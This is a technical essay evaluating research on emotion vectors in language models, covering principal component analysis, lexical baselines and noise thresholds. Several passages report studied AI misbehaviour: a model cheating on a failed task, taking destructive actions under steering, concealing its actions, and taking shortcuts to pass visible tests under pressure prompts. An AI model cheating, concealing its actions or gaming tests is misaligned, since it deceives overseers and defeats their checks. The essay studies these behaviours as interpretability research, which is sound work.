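| Curiosity | positive | explain why the task is impossible | 6 | 0 |
| Encouragement | positive | stay careful and honest | 4 | 5 |
| Shame | negative | do not fail again | 2 | 6 |
| Threat | negative | pass the benchmark or lose the project | 2 | 9 |
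| Pressure | negative | pass the visible tests, by a shortcut if necessary | 0 | 8 |
| Urgency | none | ship something that works on the visible inputs | 3 | 8 |
| Approval | none | ship something for leaders to judge | 0 | 10 |

Curiosity and encouragement are separated from the other five framings in every column. PC1 could therefore represent pleasantness, a request for honesty over results, or how often the answer contains working code, and seven framings are too few to tell which. Approval and urgency are nearly identical, which favours one of the last two readings. The demo for senior leaders in the approval message and the system outage in the urgency message differ considerably in pleasantness, but both messages tell the model to ship something.

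The choice of activation makes explanations based on the answer even more likely. Usman used the final-layer activation at the answer's last token, which mainly determines the next token. It should depend heavily on how the answer ends, such as whether it finishes with a complete block of code or stops mid-sentence at the 220-token limit. The distances between the framings and calm stay below 2.5 through layer 22, then jump to between 24 and 41 at the last layer. Part of the jump may come from larger activation values in that layer. But if the model kept track of an emotional tone from an earlier message, the middle layers should also show clearer differences.

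The behavioural results have a related problem, because the prompts contain phrases used to score the answers. An answer counts as honest if it contains a phrase such as "cannot" or "general case", and both occur in the calm and curiosity messages. It counts as taking a shortcut if it contains a phrase such as "visible tests" or "narrow shortcut", and both occur in the pressure message. Under pressure, 11 of the 20 answers counted as shortcuts, but some of these may only repeat the prompt.

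Steering could help show what the direction does, but Usman's pilot experiment gave opposite results in two models. He added the calm-to-pressure direction to the last token's activation at layer 23, on four prompts that forced a choice between option A and a shortcut, option B. In the larger model, Qwen 3.5 2B, steering towards pressure raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering towards calm lowered it to 44.8%. In the 0.8B model, on which the map is based, steering towards pressure lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%, and steering towards calm raised it to 27.2%.

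Usman suggests that the larger model may have more coherent circuits for honesty, or that four prompts are too few. The reversal could also occur simply because the direction favours one of the answer letters, A or B, over the other. No later layer processes a push at the last layer, so it changes the scores of possible next tokens almost directly, including those of the two letters. Swapping the two options in half of the prompts would test this explanation.

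### Situations instead of emotions

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) makes a similar argument about much larger studies. It proposes that emotion vectors may reflect situations that people happen to describe in emotional language. For instance, the "desperate" vector might track an agent running out of options. On this view, using more emotions and stories doesn't help, because extracting vectors from emotional stories will recover any direction that correlates with emotion, whatever the model uses it for.

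Peiris draws her evidence from Anthropic's system card (its published report) for the model Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, steering with pleasant emotion vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and steering with unpleasant ones made it less likely. In another, activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model failed at a task and fell once it found a way to cheat. Peiris argues that situations explain both patterns: an agent acts boldly when it has a clear path and looks for loopholes when it doesn't. She also notes that steering towards "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more cautious. Across the models in the system card, preference for a task correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with the arousal of the emotions the task activated, but at only −0.14 to 0.22 with their valence. The weak correlation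 with valence fits poorly with the strong link between valence and preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of her examples are less convincing. She finds it odd that the "satisfied" vector rose when the model presented a wrong proof, if the vectors are functional emotions. But people also feel satisfied with wrong proofs if they believe them. Many psychologists hold that emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation, so a direction for "my options are running out" may not be an alternative to a direction for desperation. Her proposed test is good, though. Anthropic used a different set of internal features to analyse episodes in which the model concealed its actions, and reported no emotion vectors for them. If the emotion vectors stay flat in those episodes while the other features are active, the behaviour depends on something outside the emotion space.

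In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a different objection. Brain studies find variable patterns for the same emotion across people and occasions, so to them a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned representation of the concept of fear than an emotional process. This objection limits what the vectors can be said to represent, but it doesn't undermine the geometric claims, since concepts can also differ mainly in pleasantness.

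### False positives and fragile maps

Other audits test the methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through BERT, a language model, with random weights. Several principal components still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05, because the researchers had checked many layers and components. They expect a standard correction to remove the effect, and they recommend repeating any analysis on a network with random weights. For *Under Pressure*, this would mean passing the same answers through a randomised copy of Qwen. If PC1 still separated curiosity and encouragement from the rest, the separation would reflect the wording of the answers rather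 than anything the model had learned.

A dominant first component can also have a trivial cause. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, PC1's share of the variance among the activations of individual tokens drops from 96.7% to 3.9% when the first token of each text is left out. Usman's activations come from the last token, so this artifact doesn't apply to his map.

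Random directions alone would not produce a first principal component (PC1) that holds 59.5% of the variance. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a sceptical blog post, found that five categories of unrelated words form the same geometric shape as real categories. Any handful of random directions in a high-dimensional space forms such a shape, because the directions are nearly perpendicular. But seven perpendicular vectors of equal length would spread their variance equally, at 17% per component. The 59.5% could instead come from the tone of the messages or from what they ask for.

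The most worrying audit for small studies found that emotion maps can depend heavily on extraction settings. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared maps of 21 emotions by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities. When he extracted the vectors the same way each time, from models reading short passages, five families of small models agreed at 0.74 to 0.92. When he extracted them from text that the model generated, and varied eight settings such as the number of samples, the layer and the token position, agreement within the same model fell to 0.02–0.03. Usman's vectors also come from generated text, under one choice of settings. Jeong's result doesn't show that this choice was bad, but a single map is weak evidence until other reasonable choices reproduce it.

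### What larger and better-tested studies escape

Defenders of the axes can reply that most of these objections apply only to small studies, and they are right about the objections to do with counting. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended Hollowell's earlier replication to six Gemma 2 models, using 171 emotions and a test fixed in advance. PC1 correlated with human valence ratings at 0.71 to 0.78, and PC2 with arousal ratings at 0.36 to 0.67. All twelve correlations passed a permutation test. The labels were also chosen before the analysis, since Sofroniew and colleagues had already named the axes and the human ratings date from 1977.

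Correlating scores with ratings also avoids the problem with random splits, which adding more emotions would not solve by itself. If PC1 carries 26% of the variance among 171 emotions, the direction defined by a random split of the emotions still typically has a cosine of around 0.5 with PC1. But chance correlations between scores and ratings shrink as more conditions are rated. Their typical size for $n$ rated conditions is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven conditions and 0.15 for the 45 rated emotions.

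An axis derived from few conditions can also be credible if it is then tested on outside data. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derives a valence axis from only nine emotion stories and uses it to sort film reviews. A random positive review scores above a random negative one about 87% of the time. Replacing the stories' content words with invented words lowers this to about 52%, close to chance, so the axis depends on what the stories mean and not on their sentence structure. The same method fails for arousal in text. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that processes images, and the resulting axis correlates at 0.64 with people's valence ratings of 11,811 pictures. Usman could have similarly tested his PC1 by checking whether it predicts the tone of new messages that all make the same request.

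The larger studies still don't rule out rival readings of the axes. They control for topic by using stories on the same 100 topics for every emotion. But a joyful story and a frightened one on the same topic must still differ in what happens, so pleasantness goes along with success, safety and having options, however many emotions a study includes.

Hollowell's six models also provide fewer than six independent confirmations, because they all read the same stories written by Claude and he scored the models against the same 45 words. When he resampled the stories, the valence correlations varied by only about 0.003. The choice of stories from this collection therefore matters little, but resampling them doesn't test how much the result would change with other emotions.

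Even an arousal label chosen in advance can fit loosely. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, the correlation of 0.36 means that arousal ratings account for only 13% of the variation in PC2 scores among the rated emotions, and most of what PC2 represents remains unidentified.

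## The case that the structure comes from the words and stories

The first component matches human valence ratings across 45 emotions and six models, and chance is a poor explanation for that match. On the third view, the match comes from the words and stories. Words differ in pleasantness even out of context, and stories about joy use different words from stories about fear. Averaging over thousands of such stories could therefore produce a valence axis in any system that registers which words occur. The axis would then reveal little about how a language model processes emotion.

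### Valence and arousal in ordinary words

The idea is older than language models. In 1957 Charles Osgood and two colleagues described experiments in which people rated things on scales between opposites, such as good and bad, dirty and clean, or big and small. According to *The principals of meaning* (Hollis and Westbury, 2016), three factors kept emerging from the ratings: evaluation (how pleasant something is), activity (how energetic it is) and potency (how much it can change things). Psychologists now call them valence, arousal and dominance. The same factors appeared when people rated paintings, sculptures and sonar signals, so valence can emerge as a main axis even when the subject isn't emotion. The factors weren't always independent, though. Political concepts that people rated as good also tended to be active and potent.

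Hollis and Westbury looked for these factors in static word vectors. They used Google's skip-gram model, which was trained to predict the neighbours of each word in news text and represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. Unlike an activation, this list stays the same whatever sentence the word is in. They ran a principal component analysis on 12,344 words and compared the components with eight variables, including valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness and word frequency. To limit post hoc labelling, they named a component after a variable only if each correlated more strongly with the other than with any alternative.

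PC1 correlated with word frequency (r = 0.42), PC2 with concreteness (0.64), PC5 with valence (0.50) and PC7 with dominance (0.38). No component correlated strongly enough with arousal to be labeled "arousal"; the highest correlation was 0.27, with PC2. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each word's vector and repeated the analysis, no component correlated reliably with valence, arousal or dominance.

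Valence ranked fifth across 12,344 words, most of which have nothing to do with emotion. Among emotion words alone, concreteness would vary much less and valence would probably rank higher. The word vectors also contained information about arousal, though no single component captured it. Arousal ratings correlated reliably with 37 of the 300 components, almost as many as valence ratings did (38), and earlier studies had predicted arousal ratings accurately from word vectors.

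### Gemma before its first layer

Hollowell ran the corresponding test on Gemma 2 27B. He built the emotion vectors as before from the 205,200 stories in his replication, but used the fixed vector that Gemma assigns to each token instead of the token's activation. He also recomputed the neutral directions for the cleaning step from fixed vectors, so no layer of the model ran. An average of fixed vectors ignores word order, so this embedding baseline depends only on which tokens a story contains and how often.

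| Measure | Fixed word vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 with rated valence, cleaned | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| PC1 with rated valence, raw | 0.378 | 0.681 |
| PC2 with rated arousal, cleaned | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| PC2 with rated arousal, raw | 0.282 | 0.619 |
| Variance shares of PC1 and PC2 | 23.1%, 14.5% | 26.7%, 13.4% |
| Agreement with pairwise similarities at layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

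PC1 shares 23% of its variation with the valence ratings before the first layer and 52% at layer 31 (the squared correlations). The correlation before the first layer, 0.48 over 45 emotions, is well beyond chance, so the vocabulary of the stories is enough to produce a recognisable valence axis. But the layers more than double the shared variation, so the model also computes part of valence from those words.

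The variance shares barely change, which weakens one argument for a structure common to different models. Hollowell counts the near-identical share of PC1 in Gemma and Claude (about 27% in both) among the strongest agreements in his replication. If averaging word vectors gives 23%, the two models could have similar shares just because they read similar stories.

The agreement of 0.882 measures how closely the fixed vectors and layer 31 match on the similarity of every pair of the 171 emotions. It works almost exactly like an ordinary correlation, so the fixed vectors account for about 78% (0.882²) of the variation in layer 31's similarities. Layers 0 to 11 agree with layer 31 about as well as the fixed vectors do. When the emotions are grouped into ten families, the families from the fixed vectors match those at layer 31 about as well as the least similar reruns of the layer 31 grouping match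 each other. So near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" are neighbours mainly because their stories use the same words.

Both tables come from the same stories, and any processing that keeps similar texts similar will preserve much of the first table in the second. The 78% therefore doesn't mean that 78% of Gemma's "emotion processing" happens before the first layer. A control with random weights in Gemma's layers would help here too, by indicating how much agreement remains after untrained processing.

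Arousal looks like the exception. In the cleaned vectors, its correlation with PC2 rises from 0.18 to 0.67. With 45 emotions, 0.18 is indistinguishable from zero. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build arousal itself. This is the best reply defenders of the axes have to the lexical view, because a structure absent from the words can't come from them.

The table gives two reasons to be less confident. The first comes from the raw vectors, which Hollowell treats as the primary version of this baseline. In these, arousal rises by 0.34 and valence by 0.30, so the layers seem to add about as much to one axis as to the other. The contrast between the axes comes largely from the cleaning step, which raises valence and lowers arousal in the fixed vectors.

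The other reason is that the table covers only PC2. At layer 26, PC2 alone correlates with arousal at 0.41 in absolute value, but the best combination of PC2 and PC3 reaches 0.71. At layer 31, the figures are 0.67 and 0.75. Between these layers, the model mostly rotates arousal onto PC2 and adds little information about it. The fixed vectors may also contain arousal spread over several components, as the skip-gram vectors did. Fitting arousal to several components of the fixed vectors would show whether they do, but Hollowell reports such fits only for the layers. Without those fits, the baseline supports the claim that the layers give arousal its own axis, but it doesn't show that the fixed vectors lack information about arousal.

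### Texts without emotion words

Another way to test the lexical view is to remove the emotion words. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion only through the situation, four for each combination of eight emotions and three topics. One describes a table set for two, an untouched plate, cold coffee and a small urn. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. For comparison, the study used 80 crowdsourced texts with phrases such as "I was devastated". It tested six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

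Keeman trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. One probe separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models, within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. To check that it wasn't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tested it on 24 detailed but unemotional scenes. It assigned them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional ones.

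A second probe had to identify which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed. Its score is the chance that it ranks a text with a given emotion above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. (Keeman cites 12.5% as chance, but that applies to accuracy.) The probe scored 0.998 or more with emotion words present. Without them, it scored 0.93 to 0.95 in the smallest models and 0.98 to 0.99 in the larger ones, where the words made little difference.

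These results rule out the simplest lexical explanation, that probes only detect emotion words such as "furious". They are weaker evidence against the broader explanation, that probes detect other words that predict emotion. Keeman checked the scenes against lists of emotion and sentiment words, but those lists don't include "urn", which still predicts grief. A probe that succeeds by layer 3 of 32 may well be relying on such words.

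The probe could also be identifying topics instead of emotions, for example by learning that bereavement scenes are labelled "grief". Each combination of emotion and topic has four scenes, so ordinary cross-validation nearly always trains the probe on some scenes with the same emotion and topic as the one it is tested on. Keeman designed a permutation test to check whether scenes about the same emotion but different topics resemble each other more than scenes about different emotions. None of the 48 tests (six models, eight emotions) was significant after correction for multiple testing. The lowest uncorrected p-values, 0.004 and 0.006, were both for grief. Keeman estimates that the tests had only about a 20–40% chance of detecting a real effect of the observed size, so the lack of significant results doesn't settle the question.

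In four of the six models, the activations clustered more by type of text than by emotion. Keeman attributes this to the presence or absence of emotion words, but the two sets of texts also differ in style, because one consists of people's own accounts and the other of third-person scenes. The Anthropic method avoids this problem by using one kind of story throughout. But when texts come from different sources, as in Keeman's study, something other than emotion can easily dominate the map.

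*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) addresses the shortage of texts with a larger set of scenes. It contains 192 emotional scenes across six topics, each paired with a neutral version. In one pair, a man reads the statement for his daughter's college fund. He finds that his brother has emptied the account in the emotional scene, and that the balance has grown by 4% in the neutral one. Another 48 scenes are moderately emotional, and 48 more are vivid but unemotional. The paper provides the scenes as a resource for other researchers and reports no new results about how models represent emotion.

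Its validation tests show how hard it is to take emotion out of vocabulary. An automatic emotion classifier identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Yet VADER, a tool that mainly adds up positive and negative words from a list, still separated the emotional scenes from their neutral twins (p < 10⁻⁹). The scenes contained no emotion labels, but VADER picked up words such as "death" and "died", which describe the situation. The comparison with neutral twins therefore rules out emotion words as an explanation, but other words could still be responsible.

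Keeman also lists the Anthropic stories among texts that mark their emotion with words. This is only partly fair, because the stories were written under a rule that banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Hollowell read 300 of his own stories, written under the same rule, and found that none broke it and 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. The rule still allows the rest of the vocabulary of fear or joy, such as pounding hearts and wide smiles.

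*Do LLMs "Feel"?* keeps emotion words out of the input texts and instead guides the model to express different emotions. According to its summary, any difference in activations must then come from the model's emotion mechanism. But Keeman's description of such prompts implies that the guidance names the emotion. If so, the model still reads the emotion word, in the instruction instead of the text.

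### Counting words

Training a classifier on vocabulary is the most direct way to measure what it contributes. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did this with 4,000 human-written descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. They trained several classifiers on 80% of the descriptions and tested them on the rest. One used word counts, weighted so that common words matter less. Another used the average of Llama 3.2 3B's fixed word vectors, and a third used the model's activations at layer 11.

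| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations at layer 11 | 63.6% |
| Weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Fixed word vectors | 54.5% |
| Layer-by-layer method with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Guessing | 10.0% |

Word counts alone beat guessing by 44.6 points, or 83% of the layer-11 classifier's 53.6-point margin. A paper that reported only the classifier's 63.6% and the 10% from guessing would greatly overstate what the layers contribute. The remaining nine points are still a real gain, several times larger than the sampling error with 800 test descriptions. Word counts and fixed vectors score nearly the same, which suggests that the fixed vectors add little to a plain count of the words, at least with this much training data.

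The gain over word counts depends on which emotions the classifier has to tell apart. Layer 11 activations raise accuracy from 87.5% to 98.0% for "furious" and "grateful", and from 88.1% to 97.5% for "sad" and "hopeful". For "afraid" and "terrified", accuracy is 60.3% with activations and 61.4% with word counts. The activations help most with some contrasts in pleasantness, and they don't help with this last pair, which differs mainly in intensity.

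"Angry" and "lonely" are a better test for arousal, because both are unpleasant but differ in how activated they are. Word counts separate them 91.7% of the time, and layer 11 raises this to 98.3%. Anger and loneliness also differ in subject matter, so this isn't a clean measure of arousal, but it is another reason to think the difference between activated and calm emotions may be present in the words.

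These descriptions often include emotion words such as "scared" or "thankful", which gives word counts an advantage. Keeman's matched scenes would be a harder test. Neither comparison directly measures how the emotions are arranged, because a classifier can tell ten emotions apart without placing them on a plane.

### Stories written to order

The stories raise a problem that better vocabulary controls can't solve. Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude which emotion to depict, and Claude wrote what it associates with that emotion. If Claude gives pleasant emotions happy endings and high-arousal ones a lot of movement, a model that can tell the stories apart will recover both axes from Claude's writing, even if it doesn't organise emotions that way itself.

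In the original study, the same model wrote and read the stories. Hollowell had Gemma read Claude's stories instead, but this tests only whether a different reader recovers the same map. He acknowledges this by limiting his claims to emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction". He also repeats the original team's warning that emotion in such stories may tend to be stereotyped or explicit. One sign of this is that when he ran sixteen fear-related vectors on other texts, they responded most strongly to largely the same passages, and he describes the group as behaving like a single racing-heart detector.

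Generating more stories with the same instructions can't show whether emotion vectors depend on those instructions. Such a dependence can be large, as Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, which studied directions meant to capture whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Like emotion vectors, these directions are differences between average activations. Two directions computed from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the wording of the prompts was fixed, but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the tasks were identical and the wording differed. Emotion vectors average over 100 topics and may be much less sensitive to wording, but high agreement between halves of one story collection wouldn't show that they are.

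Valence, at least, doesn't depend on stories written to order. Khan and colleagues took their eight emotion directions from comments people wrote online. A classifier given only a tweet's scores on these directions identified its sentiment 89% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. The origin of the stories matters more for arousal, and the evidence from different collections is covered later with the other replications. Hollowell proposes rerunning his whole procedure on stories by another model or by people, and repeating the embedding baseline with another model's word vectors, but he has done neither.

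### When only a number changes

The best evidence against a purely lexical account comes from prompts that are almost identical. In the Anthropic study's painkiller example, the emotional words are pleasant at either dose. An average of fixed word vectors can register the change from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg only as

$$\Delta = \frac{e_{8} - e_{1}}{N}$$

where e₈ and e₁ are the vectors for the two digits and N is the number of tokens. This difference would be the same if the user had walked 8,000 steps instead of 1,000. Nothing in it distinguishes an overdose from a long walk.

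That distinction does appear in the model's activations, but only after some processing. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference at the digit in the early layers, and the later rise in the "terrified" vector was largest at the last token before the reply. Anthropic reports that in a related prompt where the user asks for advice, "afraid" rises and "calm" falls as the dose increases.

Two other tests show the same pattern. In one, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then mentions an anniversary party in identical words. The activations on the party sentence hardly differ in the early layers, but in the later layers the "happy" vector remains more active after "good". In the other, a user reports *not* feeling an emotion. The early layers respond to the emotion word much as they do when the user does feel it, but by the late layers the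 response is close to zero.

Word counting can't explain these results, so the vectors do more than detect vocabulary. But the map could still come from word choice. It is an arrangement of 171 averages over long stories, and word choice can dominate those averages even if the model uses context when it reads a particular sentence. Gemma's fixed vectors reproduce most of the pairwise similarities without any context.

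The prompts also provide little evidence about each axis separately. Fear and calm differ in both valence and arousal, so a higher dose that raises fear and lowers calm could be moving the activations along either axis. Increasing a lottery prize instead would make a message both more exciting and more pleasant. If PC1 represents valence and PC2 represents arousal, the PC2 score should rise with both the dose and the prize, while the PC1 score should fall with the dose and rise with the prize.

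## What principal component analysis finds in noise

The emotion vectors differ because of real effects of words and context, but also because of noise from the particular texts averaged into each vector. PCA ranks directions by variance, whether the variance comes from real differences or noise, so even a table of pure noise has a PC1 that explains some of the variance and gives every emotion a score. Gemma's PC1 explains 26.7% of the variance among 171 emotions, and the PC1 of Usman's seven framings explains 59.5%. To judge these figures, we need to know how much variance PC1 would explain in tables of pure noise of the same size.

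### The matrix of inner products

Suppose every entry in the table is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². PCA normally works with the covariances between columns, but with p = 4,608 that is a matrix of 21 million entries. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, use a smaller matrix that holds the same information. If X is the table, XXᵀ is the n-by-n matrix of inner products between its rows. When a list of weights u satisfies XXᵀu = λu, multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

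$$X^{\top}X\,(X^{\top}u) = \lambda\,(X^{\top}u)$$

so the column analysis has the same nonzero variances λ. Each component's direction, Xᵀu, is a weighted sum of the rows, and the weights are the scores themselves, up to scale.

In pure noise, each diagonal entry of this matrix is the squared length of a row, a sum of p squared random numbers that is about pσ². Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated rows, which averages zero and has a typical size of √p σ². With p = 4,608 and σ² = 1, the diagonal entries are about 4,608 and the others about 68, or 1.5% as large. All rows have nearly the same length, and every pair is nearly perpendicular. Jung and Marron describe such points as lying near the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. A regular simplex is equally wide in every direction it spans, so the small off-diagonal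 entries alone determine the direction of PC1.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Those small entries add up when there are many rows. In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far they spread the variances apart. Let x be a component's variance divided by the average over all n − 1 components, and let c = (n − 1)/p. In a large table of noise, the values of x follow the density

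$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x-a)(b-x)}}{2\pi c\,x}, \qquad a = (1-\sqrt{c})^2,\quad b = (1+\sqrt{c})^2$$

between a and b, with nothing outside. The largest variance lies close to the upper edge b, so PC1's share in noise is about b/(n − 1).

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, n | 171 | 7 |
| Dimensions, p | 4,608 | 1,024 |
| c = (n − 1)/p | 0.0369 | 0.0059 |
| Upper edge, b | 1.421 | 1.159 |
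| Share if all components were equal | 0.59% | 16.7% |
| PC1 share in noise | 0.84% | 19.3% |
| PC1 share observed | 26.7% | 59.5% |

Gemma's PC1 explains 32 times as much variance as it would in noise, and Usman's explains about three times as much. Even with seven rows, the share of variance that PC1 explains in noise varies by only about half a percentage point from one random table to the next, so noise of this kind can't produce 59.5%.

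The cosines between Usman's vectors lead to the same conclusion. He subtracted the same calm average from every framing, so if the data were pure noise, that shared term would give any two of his vectors a cosine of about 0.5. The actual cosines range from −0.252 to 0.957.

### Noise that varies along few directions

Both studies pass this test easily, but it assumes isotropic noise, meaning noise that varies equally in all directions. Activations don't vary like that. Let the noise have variances λ₁, λ₂, … along perpendicular directions. A diagonal entry of the inner-product matrix is then about Σλᵢ, and an off-diagonal entry has a typical size of √(Σλᵢ²). The squared ratio of the two is the effective dimension:

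$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D = k. In the earlier worked example, the four invented emotions have variances along three directions in the ratio 72 : 16 : 8, so D = 96²/5,504 = 1.67.

The formula also gives the typical cosine between two unrelated noise vectors as 1/√D, which is 0.015 when D = 4,608 and 0.45 when D = 5. At 0.45, unrelated conditions look related, and when there are only a few conditions, several will line up along one axis by chance.

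Adding dimensions doesn't always raise D by much. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, D approaches 2.5 as dimensions are added, and the first direction's share of the variance approaches 61%. Jung and Marron prove that noise approaches the regular simplex when D grows without limit as dimensions are added. If the variances fall off as a power of their rank, D grows without limit only when they fall no faster than 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

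In trained models, measured values of D are far below p. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several 12-layer, GPT-2-sized models with 768-dimensional activations. Their effective dimension was about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, recorded about 500,000 token activations from several kinds of model. A single direction dominated the variance in transformers, the standard design, but was much less dominant in Mamba models, which process text without attention, the step that mixes information between tokens. In a hybrid of the two, PC1's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed.

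Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested whether the dominant direction holds more information. They trained classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the activations, then removed the top components. Accuracy fell about equally in both kinds of model, although the top component carried much more variance in the transformers. A direction can therefore dominate the variance without being especially meaningful.

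These figures describe variation between tokens, whereas the noise in an emotion map is variation between averages of whole texts. The closest measurement is in Hollowell's study of six Gemma models. He averaged each model's fixed word vectors over emotionally neutral dialogues, and in every model three components carried half of the variance between dialogues. D is then at most 1/(3 × (1/6)²) = 12, the limit if those three components were equal and the other half of the variance were spread evenly over infinitely many components. Khan and colleagues found that one component carried over 99% of the variance on neutral text in two Qwen2.5 models, which puts D barely above one.

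The next table gives PC1's approximate average share when noise is spread equally over D directions. The figures include a correction for small data tables like these, where PC1's variance usually falls somewhat below the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge.

| Effective dimension of the noise | PC1 share, n = 7 | PC1 share, n = 171 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |
| 25 | 31% | 7% |
| 70 | 25% | 4% |
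| All dimensions equal | 19% | 0.8% |

The top left figure can be checked without an approximation for large tables. For normally distributed noise with five equal directions and six components, the squares of the variance shares add up to (6 + 5 + 1)/(6 × 5 + 2) = 0.375 on average. PC1's average share is at least this average and at most its square root, so it lies between 37.5% and 61%.

Usman's 59.5% would be unremarkable if his noise had an effective dimension of five, but far above chance if it had an effective dimension of 70, as at the last layer of Oskin's models. Usman's vectors also come from the last layer, but of a different kind of model, and he doesn't report how the 20 answers within each tone vary. So the percentage alone doesn't show whether PC1 reflects the tones or the noise.

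The right-hand column raises a different problem, because noise in five directions would give 171 conditions a PC1 of 25%, close to Gemma's 26.7%. Its PC2 would be slightly over 20%, compared with Gemma's 13.4%, but some noise spread less evenly across directions could match both. With this many conditions, the observed shares are close to the true shares of whatever made the vectors differ. They show that one direction dominates, but we need to know how large the noise is to tell whether noise or emotion is responsible.

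### What averaging does to the noise

Averaging more texts shrinks all the λᵢ by the same factor, which cancels in the formula for D. A table of pure noise therefore has the same typical PC1 share whether each row averages 20 texts or 1,200. Averaging more texts does, however, make the noise smaller relative to the real differences between emotions.

The noise that remains in Gemma is very small. Hollowell resampled the 1,200 stories for each emotion 1,000 times, and PC1's share varied with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. He also compared pairs of resampled sets by computing the cosine between their tables of emotion similarities. In every model, the cosine was 0.9976 or higher for at least 95% of the pairs.

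The near-synonyms in the word list give another estimate of the noise. The stories about "afraid" and "scared" are separate sets, so their noise is independent and can only make the two vectors less similar. If a fraction f of each vector's squared length were noise, their cosine could hardly exceed 1 − f. The cosine is 0.987, so f is at most about 1.3% for this pair. The fraction is probably higher for emotions with short vectors, which according to Hollowell are diffuse, unpleasant ones such as "troubled" and "upset". The estimate also leaves out the effect of anything the two sets of stories have in common, such as their author.

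Noise from the choice of stories can't explain components with 27%, 13% and 12% of the variance.

### When a real direction becomes detectable

Suppose there is one real direction v, such as valence, and the emotions' true scores along it have variance ℓ. Everything else that makes the vectors differ counts as noise, whether it comes from the texts or from other properties of the emotions. If this noise has variance σ² in every dimension, PCA detects v only when

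$$\ell > \sigma^2\sqrt{p/n}$$

Below this threshold, the largest variance stays at the Marchenko–Pastur edge, where it would be with noise alone, and PC1 is nearly perpendicular to v, so the results give no sign that a real direction exists. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described the sudden change at this threshold for tables of complex numbers in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). Debashis Paul and others extended the theory to tables of real numbers and to the directions of the principal components, and *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (2018) covers data that aren't normally distributed.

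Dividing both sides by the total noise variance, pσ², shows that when the noise is isotropic, the direction only has to add more than 1/√(np) of that total. This is 0.11% for Gemma and 1.2% for Usman's map. When the noise is uneven, replacing p with D gives a rough threshold, which is about 17% for seven conditions and D = 5. A small study that finds no arousal axis is therefore weak evidence against one.

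### Good scores from a poor direction

Above the threshold, PCA recovers the emotions' scores better than the direction they lie along. Let γ = p/n, and measure ℓ in units of σ². *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the formula for the cosine between PC1 and v:

$$\cos^2(\text{PC1}, v) = \frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+\gamma/\ell}$$

Swapping the roles of rows and columns turns γ into 1/γ and ℓ into ℓ/γ, which gives the correlation between the PC1 scores and the true scores:

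$$r^2(\text{scores}) = \frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+1/\ell}$$

For Gemma's table, with γ = 27, the threshold is ℓ = √27 = 5.2. At twice the threshold, ℓ = 10.4 and γ/ℓ² = 1/4, so the squared cosine is 0.75/3.60 = 0.208 and the squared correlation is 0.75/1.10 = 0.684. The cosine is therefore 0.46 and the correlation 0.83.

| Variance ℓ, as a multiple of the threshold | Cosine of PC1 with the true direction | Correlation of scores with the true scores | PC1 share |
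|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83% |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.7% |

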